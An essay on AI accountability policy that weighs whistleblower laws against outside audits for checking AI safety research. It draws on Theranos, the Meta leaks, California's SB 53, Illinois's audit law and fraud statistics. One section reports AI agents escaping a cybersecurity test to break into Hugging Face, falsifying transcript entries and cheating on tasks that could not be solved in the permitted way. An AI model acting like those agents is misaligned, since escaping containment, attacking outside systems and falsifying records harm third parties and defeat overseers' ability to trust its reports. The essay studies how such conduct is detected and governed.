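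Officials responded mostly by requesting documents. On 17 September, a bipartisan group of senators asked Zuckerberg for all of Meta's internal research on the safety of under-13s on its platforms, along with its procedures for reviewing research proposals, according to *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta* (2025), from Senator Blackburn's office. Unlike a subpoena, such a letter does not compel an answer. Senator Chris Coons used the hearing to call for new transparency laws, according to his office's *Senator Coons calls for passage of transparency and accountability laws* (2025), whereas the inspectors at Theranos had been able to act under existing law.

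### Hidden research and invalid research

Haugen's main complaint was that Facebook had hidden research, and she did not need to show that the research was flawed. Cheung's was that Theranos's tests were invalid. A company can both hide research and run invalid tests, as Theranos did when it kept its failed checks from the public, but proving each requires different evidence.

It is easier for an outsider to verify that a company hid research using documents alone. A journalist who has the Instagram slide can compare it with the company's public statements without repeating the survey. Even if the survey was weak, as the company suggested, the slide shows what Facebook's researchers had told colleagues while the company was reassuring the public.

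This evidence is limited because someone selected the leaked documents. One slide can prove that Facebook knew about one finding, but proving that lawyers distorted a whole research programme requires far more, because an outsider has to know what the other studies found and which studies never took place. Meta's complaint about selective leaks is strongest on this point.

Invalid research can look sound on paper. Holmes sent Walgreens three reports that praised the Theranos device, and described them as the work of the drug companies GlaxoSmithKline, Pfizer and Schering-Plough. Theranos had written them, and Holmes had added the companies' logos herself. One investor called the supposed Pfizer report the most extensive evidence he had of the technology's reliability. He could have studied it closely without discovering that Pfizer hadn't written it, but a phone call to Pfizer might have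 revealed this.

Raw records help more than finished reports, though some are much easier to interpret than others. The appeals court thought that Cheung needed no scientific training to infer from repeated failures that the Edison was unreliable, just as someone who owns several toasters of the same model can suspect the design if they all burn the bread. Pandori compared the two kinds of machine and testified that only an expert would appreciate the gaps between their results, because the gaps "don't look large". A generalist lawyer at a regulator could act quickly on Cheung's evidence but would need a specialist to assess Pandori's.

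Repeating a test is sometimes the surest way to check it. G2 Intelligence's *Theranos Faces New Challenges and Increasing Federal Scrutiny* mentions a study in which researchers at Mount Sinai, in New York, compared Theranos's results for 60 people with those of other laboratories. This kind of check requires a product that outsiders can buy and a second laboratory they trust.

The allegations of 2025 show how hiding research can also make it invalid. Suppose Meta surveys 1,000 teenagers about virtual reality but bars its researchers from asking anything likely to bring up dieting, and only ten teenagers mention it. If the company then says that dieting concerns affect 1% of teenage users, the figure doesn't measure how common those concerns are, because the survey avoided the subject. Outsiders couldn't detect this from the published numbers; they would have to see the instructions given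 to the researchers. An insider's account of how the lawyers edited a questionnaire can therefore matter more than the results.

If the researchers are right about the lawyers' motives, Haugen's disclosure also had the perverse effect of making Meta cut back on candid research, because the company had seen that it could end up in a newspaper. Whistleblower laws don't require an employer to continue such research.

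### How far the comparison with AI research goes

A single AI safety claim can have both faults. If a developer runs a test twenty times and publishes only the one run that passed, a researcher could prove the omission with the run logs, much as Haugen did with slides. If the test items have leaked, all twenty results may be worthless even if the company publishes them all.

Theranos's proficiency testing is probably its closest parallel to flawed AI safety research. The company sent outsiders results from one machine and used another on patients. An AI developer could similarly report tests of a model with strict safeguards and then release it with weaker ones, or test an early version and sell a later one. An employee could use deployment records to show that the tested and released systems differed, without anyone first having to settle how to measure deception.

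Cheung's strongest evidence came from testing a sample whose concentration she already knew, so the result was either within the accepted range or outside it. The comparison with AI safety research fails here because a test for deception has no equivalent sample. Researchers can deliberately train a model to lie and see whether the test catches it. This is useful, but such a model may behave quite differently from one that learned to lie without anyone noticing, so a test's success on the first is weak evidence that it would catch the second.

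AI safety tests also have no accepted range of results. CMS could compare Theranos's troponin results with those of every other participant. If a deception test finds that a model lies in 2% of scenarios, there is no official standard for whether that is acceptable, and a rival's 1% may come from easier scenarios. Many AI safety claims have no agreed test at all. A researcher who calls her company's test unsound is therefore likely to meet colleagues who disagree in good faith, as in version B of the hypothetical case. Balwani, by contrast, was shown failed checks and responded with insults.

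This also weakens the regulator. CMS could cite five conditions in its regulations that Theranos had not met and reject a plan of correction that left out documents. SB 53 gives California's Attorney General no such list of conditions, and the European AI Office would first have to show what the "state of the art" in evaluation was.

The gap is narrower for flaws in how a company carried out a test. An official with access to the training data and logs can check whether 120 of 200 test items appeared in the training data, and whether any person read the transcripts that an AI agent graded, without deciding what deception is. A researcher who reports those facts gives the official evidence fairly close to Cheung's failed controls. If she reports only that the model may be deceptive, the official must first devise a test.

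## What third-party review does

Third-party review is a planned examination of a developer's safety claims by an outside body, with agreed access and a report at the end. It can let outsiders see training data and test logs without an employee having to risk her job. In the United States it has depended almost entirely on developers' consent, but Illinois has passed a law that makes it compulsory from 2028. OpenAI's recent experience illustrates what reviewers can do when a company gives them access.

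### The Hugging Face investigation

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate how its agents had behaved when they escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems earlier that month. Two were from METR, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), sets out their findings and the terms on which they worked.

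The three were originally going to spend two days at OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of one of its models for the analysis. They estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. They had seven questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed.

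Everything else was out of scope, including the questions a regulator would probably have started with: whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the company's planned remedies would help.

The reviewers received 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their raw chains of thought. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the model that was mainly responsible, and they had to ask OpenAI for each dataset because they could not search its systems themselves.

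A company that answers such requests also chooses what the reviewers see. On the first two visits, the reviewers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI added a much larger set, selected by a simple search for any agent that had touched the message board. To test whether this set was complete, the reviewers drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

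The method works because reviewers can check each record against the other. If 3% of the messages came from agents missing from the set, the chance of tracing all 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A company that wanted to hide some of its agents would have to remove them from both records.

The main surprise was that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, when people had previously believed it was one or two (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). It is hard to say how much of this OpenAI would have disclosed on its own, because its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published the same day, 26 August, acknowledges that the outside assessment informed the company's analysis. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still thought OpenAI had left some matters undisclosed.

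Two other findings bear on the quality of internal research. An estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks in the cybersecurity test were impossible to solve in the permitted way, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious experiments in falsification, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Safety researchers rely on transcripts to learn what a model did, so any falsification is a problem for them.

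### What the reviewers could publish

The reviewers were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. In return, they stated at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they could not describe in the text. They wrote that it had not. One gap they did describe concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model.

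This is a sensible arrangement for a voluntary review. Readers can't see what is missing, but they learn whether the reviewers think it matters. The arrangement relies on the reviewers' willingness to embarrass a company whose permission they will need for future reviews. Air-accident investigators are in a stronger position because they have a legal right to examine the wreckage and the airline does not edit their report.

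The reviewers also faced the problem in the hypothetical case, where AI agents do the research and nobody checks enough of it. They could not read all the transcripts, many of which were millions of words long or more, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, made mistakes that took the reviewers some time to catch, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. The reviewers could not rule out that these agents had lied to them. They disclosed all this, and they say they could not have done the job in the time available without AI help.

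METR does not consider such a short investigation sufficient. According to The Decoder, it wants outsiders to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether a developer's remedies address the causes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

### Checking compliance and checking research

A compliance audit establishes whether a developer did what the law required or what it had promised. A developer can pass that audit even if its research result is wrong, so a separate research check is needed to establish whether the result is right.

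Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test every new model for deception on at least 200 scenarios and to have a person approve the automated grades. A compliance auditor counts 200 scenarios in the test log and finds the form on which a manager approved the grades. The developer has kept its promise, so the auditor has no reason to look further and discover that 120 of the scenarios were in the training data, or that the manager signed the form without reading a single transcript.

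Someone checking the research would search the training data for the scenarios, read and regrade a sample of the transcripts, then write new scenarios and test the model on them. If the model answered honestly in 98% of the old scenarios and 70% of the new ones, the published claim would be in serious doubt. This takes longer and requires much deeper access. It also requires judgment, because the managers may say that the new scenarios are unrealistic.

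Compliance audits are still worth having. They catch companies that skipped their tests, and two competent auditors should usually reach the same conclusion. But a company that writes an undemanding framework will find the audit easy to pass.

The METR investigation was closer to checking research, because the reviewers worked from raw records and tested whether those records were complete. But they were reconstructing an incident, and OpenAI had not asked them to verify any claim it had published about a model's safety.

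### Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Wilson Sonsini. The requirement is in SB 315, enacted as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which copies much of California's SB 53, including the definitions of catastrophic risk, covered employee and large frontier developer. California's legislators dropped a similar audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it.

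A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have access to experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

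The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must normally describe what kind of material it removed and why. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy. They can request access to the report, but the Act lets the developer redact that version as well. A developer that fails to hire an auditor faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

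The audit covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section", so the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has published the right documents and followed its own framework. But the same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who takes that ban seriously would have to ask whether the company's published test results are misleading, which would be hard to do without looking at the research. Like SB 53, the Act exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, so the auditor would also have to judge whether the company's statements were reasonable.

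Few auditors will probably read their task this way. The developer chooses and pays them, and a report that the company has "substantially complied" is much easier to defend than a finding that its deception test was worthless. But the Act requires auditors to describe their methods and the information they reviewed. Unless the developer has redacted that part, readers of the published report should be able to tell whether an auditor opened the test data or only checked that a test took place.

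### The whistleblower clause in the Illinois law

The Illinois Act protects covered employees who report a violation of the Act or a danger of the kind that California's SB 53 covers. It improves on SB 53 by also letting employees report to the state's emergency management agency, since SB 53 leaves out California's equivalent agency. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) attributes the improvement to the anonymous internal channel with monthly updates that large developers must run, but SB 53 already requires the same channel.

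The clause is weaker in other respects. Unlike SB 53, the Illinois Act creates no right to sue. It also sets no penalty for retaliation. A researcher who lost her job would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the new law leaves in place.

The auditor is also not on the list of recipients. Suppose a researcher in Chicago learns that her managers have given the auditor the results of one test run and withheld those of the other nineteen. The new Act does not protect her if she emails the auditor, but it does if she tells the Attorney General, because withholding material that the auditor reasonably needs is a violation. The Attorney General would then have to contact the auditor, who might have finished the audit by then. The auditor might also never meet her, because the Act gives the auditor a right to materials but does not mention interviews with staff.

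The omission is hard to justify because the Act already gives the auditor access to the company's secrets and lets the developer impose confidentiality. After the disputed dismissals at OpenAI, staff also have reason to be careful about informal contact with reviewers.

### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026, California passed two laws about AI auditors, neither of which requires developers to hire an auditor. SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess.

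Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, called it a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments in his office's statement, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. But the law expressly does not require anyone to undergo an audit. BSA, a trade group for software companies, thought a designation scheme was premature because California had no general audit requirement. The state could reply that finding competent auditors takes time, and that it would be unwise to start looking only after audits became compulsory.

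A developer might volunteer for an audit because it could matter in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, SB 813 makes an audit under a recognised standard relevant to the case, though not conclusive.

The final version of SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An earlier draft, described in a California Assembly analysis, also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", which might have included the quality of the research. The state will look for broader expertise in designated organisations than these audits require, so the organisations may be well qualified to check research even where no Californian law requires it.

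The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. An auditor may not seek a job with a company it is auditing, or take on an audit if a business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. The public can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency.

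AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the company it audited. Under SB 813, designated organisations send the agency and the Legislature annual reports on their standards and methods, which need not contain findings about any particular model. An audit in California could therefore find serious problems that are reported only to the developer. AB 1405 also forbids registered auditors from retaliating against their employees for certain kinds of whistleblowing. This partly protects a junior auditor whose firm ignores a contaminated test, but it does not stop the developer from hiring a different firm the next year.

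### Federal and European law

The federal FRONTIER Act would also require independent review, but the reviewers' task and the audience for their reports could change before any vote.

Illinois has tried to influence federal audit requirements. A developer can satisfy the Illinois Act by following a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent, but that law must require independent audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks" and its incident reporting. An audit of a risk assessment sounds closer to a research check than the compliance audit that Illinois itself requires. This option would matter only if Congress left the Illinois law in force.

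The European Union comes closest to requiring a check of the research. Companies that signed the safety chapter of its voluntary Code of Practice have agreed to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip this outside testing if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. The evaluators' reports go to the AI Office as part of the company's report on the model. Because the evaluators run their own tests, their results can contradict the company's, but the company selects the evaluators.

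Since 2 August 2026, Article 92 of the AI Act has also let the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself, whether or not the developer agrees. It can do so if the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses can be fined.

Officials could check for a contaminated test by writing new scenarios and seeing whether the model did as well on them, without having to find the leaked items in the training data. But a small evaluation team cannot repeat every test a developer runs, so officials would need a reason to choose that one.

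### The promises of September 2026

AI companies also promised outside review in September 2026. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators to be embedded in AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force but provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

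The two commitments would probably produce different kinds of review. An auditor of internal controls examines whether the company has suitable procedures and follows them. An embedded evaluator could watch researchers design and run a test, and might notice that they had discarded nineteen results. Someone who arrived after publication would find that much harder to discover. But after a year of sharing an office with the staff, the evaluator might be less inclined to write a harsh report. Much also depends on who pays, whether the company can end the arrangement, and who decides what the evaluator publishes.

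It is unclear how far the companies had carried out these promises by early December. Breaking one would not in itself violate California's SB 53 unless a large developer had written it into its published framework. But if a company announced that embedded evaluators had full access to its safety research while it was keeping the deception tests from them, a covered employee who knew would be protected if they reported the misleading statement to the Attorney General, though the evaluators would not have that protection.

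## Whether disclosures can replace third-party review

California's legislators dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 but kept its whistleblower chapter, so the state relies on insiders for much of the checking that auditors might have done. In the hypothetical case, a researcher finds that AI agents ran most of a deception test and that the test items had leaked into the training data. The table shows how far three bodies of law would protect her. The SB 53 entries are for a covered employee of a large developer in California. The S. 1792 entries apply the bill as introduced, as if Congress had passed it. The EU entries are for a researcher in Dublin who works on a model with systemic risk. In every case, she reports the flaw to a public authority.

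| | Version A: the company published the claim and its managers knew about the flaws | Version B: the company published the claim and its managers honestly thought the flaws too small to matter | Version C: the company uses the model in-house and has published nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, because the claim is misleading and the managers cannot plead good faith | Yes, if she has reasonable cause to believe that the claim was misleading and unreasonable | Only if the result went into a summary for the state, the test broke a promise in the company's framework, or she can point to a specific danger of catastrophe |
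| S. 1792 | Yes, because federal law prohibits deceptive claims to consumers | Yes, if she reasonably believes that the claim deceived consumers | Only if she reasonably believes that the company has failed to respond to a specific danger |
| EU law | Yes, because a worthless evaluation breaches Article 55 of the AI Act | Yes, if she reasonably believes that the evaluation fell below the required standard | Unclear, because the Act may not apply to a model that a company uses only in-house |

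Her protection gets weaker from version A to version C. In B she loses the evidence that the managers knew, and in C she also loses the public claim.

The two American laws mostly require a researcher to show more than a bad test, such as a misleading claim or a specific danger. Only EU law sets a standard for the test itself, so it best protects a researcher who knows just that the test was bad.

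Unfortunately, her report might be most useful in Version C. Outside researchers can question a company's published claim about a model it sells and try the model themselves, but they cannot question a result in an internal file they have never heard of.

### The case for relying on insiders

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement supporting S. 1792 that AI industry employees have "firsthand knowledge of practices that may jeopardize public safety" (Office of Senator Coons, 2025). A researcher who ran a deception test would know, for example, that nineteen earlier runs failed, who objected, and where the records are. An auditor has to reconstruct this from what the company provides. Even with OpenAI's cooperation, the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face incident spent six days at the company on that one episode.

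A whistleblower law also costs the public very little until somebody uses it, while a yearly audit costs money even when nothing is wrong. Insiders can act at any time, so a researcher can report a claim on the day the company publishes it. A developer may release several models between annual audits, and by the time the auditors get to a claim, the company may have replaced the model it describes.

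Whistleblower protections can also deter misleading research without anyone reporting it. A manager who wants to publish the one good run out of twenty has to consider everyone who saw the other nineteen. He can prepare for an auditor's visit, but he can't know which colleague might call the Attorney General, or when. That worry may lead him to publish all twenty results.

On this view, a legislature can require developers to publish their claims, forbid misleading ones, protect the people who know which claims are misleading, and require nothing more. An analysis for the California Legislature similarly describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency".

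These arguments are persuasive for an insider who knows that a claim is false and wants to report it, but disclosures can replace third-party review only if many other conditions are also met.

### What a successful disclosure requires

Insiders can disclose a flaw only if they know about it. Someone probably knows when managers conceal a bad result, because concealment usually takes more than one person. That is much less likely when the whole team has made the same mistake. If everyone who worked on a deception test believes that near-copies of the test items in the training data are harmless, nobody has anything to report. An outsider who was taught differently might see the problem within an hour. Insiders therefore have their greatest advantage over auditors when managers conceal a bad result, and may have none when the whole team shares an honest mistake.

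The law then has to protect whoever knows about the flaw, who may be an engineer without responsibility for catastrophic risk, a contractor, or an employee of an outside testing firm. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 does not protect evaluation providers even when they take part in a government investigation. If an official wanted to question the people who ran a test, the law might protect only some of them.

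A researcher must also be willing to speak, which depends only partly on legal protection. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues do not claim to know who is right, but they argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that everyone still at the company can see this. A researcher deciding whether to report a bad test will probably give more weight to what happened to her colleague than to the burden of proof in the Labor Code.

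Next, the report has to reach someone who can judge it. A lawyer in the Attorney General's office can understand a forged signature, but it takes technical expertise to judge whether it matters that 30 of 200 test items resemble passages in the training data. The company will have experts ready to say it doesn't matter. The Institute for Law & AI says the Attorney General and California's Office of Emergency Services both need access to specialised expertise to evaluate reports about catastrophic AI risk.

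Finally, the recipient of a disclosure needs the power to act on it. Under the Transparency Act, California's Attorney General can seek a penalty for a misleading claim but cannot make the company rerun the test. The European AI Office, by contrast, can demand access to a model and evaluate it.

### An example with invented numbers

Simple arithmetic shows how quickly these conditions add up. Every figure here is invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

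Suppose a developer has published a flawed safety claim, and there is a 0.8 chance that somebody at the company knows about the flaw. If somebody knows, there is a 0.3 chance that she is willing to report it, given how well the law protects her. If she reports it, there is a 0.5 chance that the recipient can judge the research, and if so, a 0.5 chance that the recipient can act. The chance that disclosure leads to action on the flaw is then 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6%.

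If auditors examine a random 30% of the developer's claims and find 60% of the flaws in those claims, their chance of finding a given flaw is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%. If disclosures and audits work independently, the chance that at least one reveals the flaw is 1 − (0.94 × 0.82), or about 23%.

The comparison slightly favors the audit, because the 6% counts only flaws that somebody acts on, while the 18% counts every flaw the auditors find. If somebody acts on half of the auditors' findings as well, the audit's figure falls to 9%. That is still higher than the figure for disclosure, but under either method more than nine flaws in ten lead to no action.

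Auditors could also interview staff in private, and some people who would never have contacted a government office may answer a direct question. The table shows the effect of this and one other change, with the audit's findings held at the original 18%.

| Invented scenario | Disclosure alone | Disclosure and audit together |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 6% | 23% |
| Interviews double willingness among all staff | 12% | 28% |
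| Interviews double willingness only among staff who worked on the sampled claims | 8% | 24% |
| No interviews, but recipients' competence and power to act both rise to 0.9 | 19% | 34% |

Auditors gain little from interviewing only people who worked on the claims they are already examining, because they would find most of those flaws anyway. They gain more if they also interview everyone else. The last row suggests that a state might gain more from hiring a few people who understand AI research, and giving them real powers, than from persuading more employees to come forward. Willingness would have to rise from 0.3 to 0.9 for disclosure to match the audit if all other figures kept their original values.

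The assumption of independence is probably wrong. Insiders may report the same obvious flaws that auditors find, and with complete overlap the combined figure is only 18%. A company that frightens its employees may also give auditors incomplete files, so both methods could fail at the same company. On the other hand, insiders may notice what auditors miss, such as runs that the company deleted. With no overlap, the combined figure is 24%. The degree of overlap therefore has little effect on the total here, but it determines whether the whistleblower law contributes nothing, six percentage points, or something in between.

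### Who exposes corporate fraud

Nobody has done a comparable study of AI safety research, and the closest evidence comes from financial fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles on each remaining case to identify who first exposed the fraud. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's management or board.

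Employees exposed 17% of those 152 cases, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10% and the SEC 7%. Journalists and industry regulators, who had no formal duty to look for securities fraud, exposed 13% each. The true share for employees may be higher, because some could have secretly tipped off a journalist or regulator who then got the credit.

Dyck and colleagues' study of fraud supports part of the case for relying on insiders. The researchers found that people with inside information were considerably more likely to expose a fraud, probably because they come across the evidence in their ordinary work. But no group exposed even a fifth of the cases, and the study gives little reason to think that employees alone would be enough.

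It also reports that 82% of the employee whistleblowers whose names became public alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their jobs. Of all the employee whistleblowers, 45% had not identified themselves individually. A system that replaces auditors with insiders may look cheap partly because the insiders bear costs such as losing their jobs.

The findings on changes in the law give less support to whistleblower protection. Dyck and colleagues compared frauds that came to light before and after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Over that period, Congress protected whistleblowers at listed companies through Sarbanes-Oxley, and a new auditing standard gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud. The auditors' share of detections rose from 6% to 24%, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that protecting employees had any effect. Their data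 end in 2004, about two years after Sarbanes-Oxley, so the law may not have had enough time to work. Still, the comparison suggests that auditors detect more fraud when they are given more responsibility for finding it.

Money seems to have had more effect than job protection. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, an employee who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30% of what it recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% elsewhere. Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 offers a reward. Copying the health-care formula wouldn't achieve much under SB 53, because 30% of its $1 million maximum penalty is only $300,000. Successful whistleblowers in the study who sued under the rewards law received $46.7 million on average.

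More recent figures favour tips even more strongly. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases that its examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and 55% of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds. External audits detected about 2%, although 83% of the organisations had their financial statements externally audited.

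Those figures are a weak argument for abolishing audits, because the median loss was $104,000, and an auditor who checks whether a large company's accounts are broadly accurate is not looking for thefts of that size. The frauds that external auditors did find were larger, with a median loss more than twice that of frauds uncovered by tips. The type of audit also seems to matter. Organisations that carried out surprise audits had median losses 50% lower than those that did not, and they detected frauds 50% faster. They may have been better run in other ways, but the figures are still a reason to let AI auditors choose which claims to examine without warning the developer.

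### Whether the law keeps its promise

Whistleblowers who take legal action over retaliation often fail. The Center for Public Integrity (2011) obtained figures from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the part of the Labor Department that investigates Sarbanes-Oxley complaints. From 2002 to 20 May 2011, OSHA upheld 21 complaints and dismissed 1,211, a success rate of less than 2%. Another 291 ended in settlements, and 237 employees withdrew their complaints.

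The record looks less hopeless if every settlement counts as a success, because about 18% of the complaints then ended well for the employee. GAO, Congress's audit office, reached a similar figure for the whistleblower complaints that OSHA closed in fiscal year 2007. OSHA's data showed a favourable outcome in 21%, nearly all of them settlements, but GAO found recording errors and thought the true figure might be about 19%. A settlement can mean anything from reinstatement to a modest payment, so even these percentages may overstate how well the system worked for employees.

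Low success rates do not prove that OSHA treated good complaints badly. Some employees will have complained about firings unrelated to whistleblowing, and many others lost because they worked for a listed company's private subsidiary, a gap that Congress has since closed. Employees with strong evidence may also settle before OSHA decides, which leaves it with the weaker complaints.

The Labor Department's record matters for AI because S. 1792 would require researchers to file complaints there first, although they could sue if the department took more than 180 days to decide. SB 53 instead lets employees go straight to a California court, though nobody yet knows how often they will win.

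### Frauds that never enter the data

The detection studies include only frauds that became public, a serious limitation that Dyck and colleagues acknowledge. They leave out frauds that nobody found, those that companies caught early and kept quiet, and those that managers decided not to commit.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that managers are tempted to commit 100 frauds. Fear of the auditors stops 40. Of the 60 that go ahead, tips expose 20, auditors expose 2 and nobody discovers the other 38. In a study of detected fraud, tips would account for 20 of 22 cases, or 91%, even though audits prevented twice as many frauds as tips exposed.

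These samples also leave out frauds that people didn't commit because they feared whistleblowers, so correcting for deterrence could shift the comparison in either direction. The studies can show which methods found the known frauds, but not what would happen if a government abolished one of those methods.

Fraud statistics also apply to some flawed research better than others. The person who commits a fraud knows about it, and often a colleague does too. Version A is similar, so insiders will probably be important there. In version B, the managers think they have done nothing wrong, and most of their colleagues may agree. Fraud statistics provide very little evidence about who would notice an honest mistake in a deception test, or whether anyone would.

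### When AI agents do the research

The case for relying on insiders depends on people doing the work, which is becoming less true at AI companies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work. Anthropic produced the figure itself, using its own models to make the ratings. The figure covers research and development in general, so the share for safety tests could be higher or lower.

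If agents design a test, run it and grade the answers, fewer people can notice that something has gone wrong. In the invented example, the 30% chance that somebody is willing to speak could come from five researchers who all saw the flaw, each with a 7% chance of reporting it (1 − 0.93⁵ is about 0.30). If agents take over the work of four of them and the fifth becomes a supervisor, the chance that somebody speaks falls to 7%, and the chance that disclosure leads to action falls from 6% to 1.4%. Even that estimate is generous, because it assumes that one supervisor is as likely to discover the flaw as five researchers were.

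The supervisor may also find the flaw hard to recognise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two case studies cannot establish how often agents produce bad research. However, these authors had already spent months on the same questions, and a company where agents have done a safety test from the start may have nobody with that kind of knowledge.

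An AI agent grading transcripts might itself notice the flaw and write in its notes that many of the scenarios look like text from the training data. No whistleblower statute would treat this as a protected disclosure. SB 53 protects employees (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the U.S. Senate bill protects paid workers, and the EU directive protects persons. A company that deleted the note, or retrained the model to stop writing such notes, would not be retaliating against anyone these laws protect.

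An AI agent has no salary for employment law to protect, and its warning has no legal effect until a person reads it and passes it on. An engineer who passed it on would have the same protection as for any other report, and the warning would help to show that she had reasonable cause for her belief.

One good reply to this argument is that agents leave records. A human team can drop nineteen bad runs after a conversation, and two years later nobody remembers how many there were. Agents normally log every run, with times and settings. An engineer with access to the logs could find all twenty runs in a single search, even for projects she had never worked on, and the logs would be better proof than her memory. In some companies, one curious person with that access might be able to discover more than a whole department could before.

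How much this helps depends on the company. Somebody needs a reason to search through thousands of logs, and the developer decides who has access and how long it keeps them. SB 53 requires a developer to keep for five years anything it redacts from its published safety documents, but it has no similar rule for test logs. The logs may also contain false entries, as some transcripts from the Hugging Face incident did. A search usually leaves its own record, so if the Attorney General asks about nineteen missing runs, the company can look up who searched for them last month.

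An auditor with the same logs as an insider can search them openly. As AI agents do more of the research, insiders' knowledge advantage over auditors shrinks, and a legal right to inspect the records becomes more valuable.

### Objections to wider disclosure

Protecting more people and letting them report to more recipients would easily fix some of the weaknesses of disclosure. Developers have reasonable objections, most obviously that secrets will leak. A log that proves a test was flawed may also reveal how the company trains its models, and a list of the prompts that made a model describe a pathogen is dangerous in itself.

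The risk of a disclosure depends mainly on who receives the information and whether it has to leave the company. None of the three laws gives employees an unrestricted right to go straight to a newspaper. If an outside auditor is already working on the premises, an employee can tell the auditor which folder to open without copying anything. Adding auditors to the list of protected recipients could therefore reduce the number of sensitive files that employees take out of the company.

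Employees will also report some sound claims by mistake. Suppose, in another invented case, that a developer makes 200 safety claims, of which 20 are flawed. Employees report 30% of the flawed claims and 5% of the sound ones. The authorities receive 6 correct reports and 9 mistaken ones, so most reports are wrong even though employees are six times as likely to report a flawed claim as a sound one. Each mistaken report takes up the company's time and may delay a useful product.

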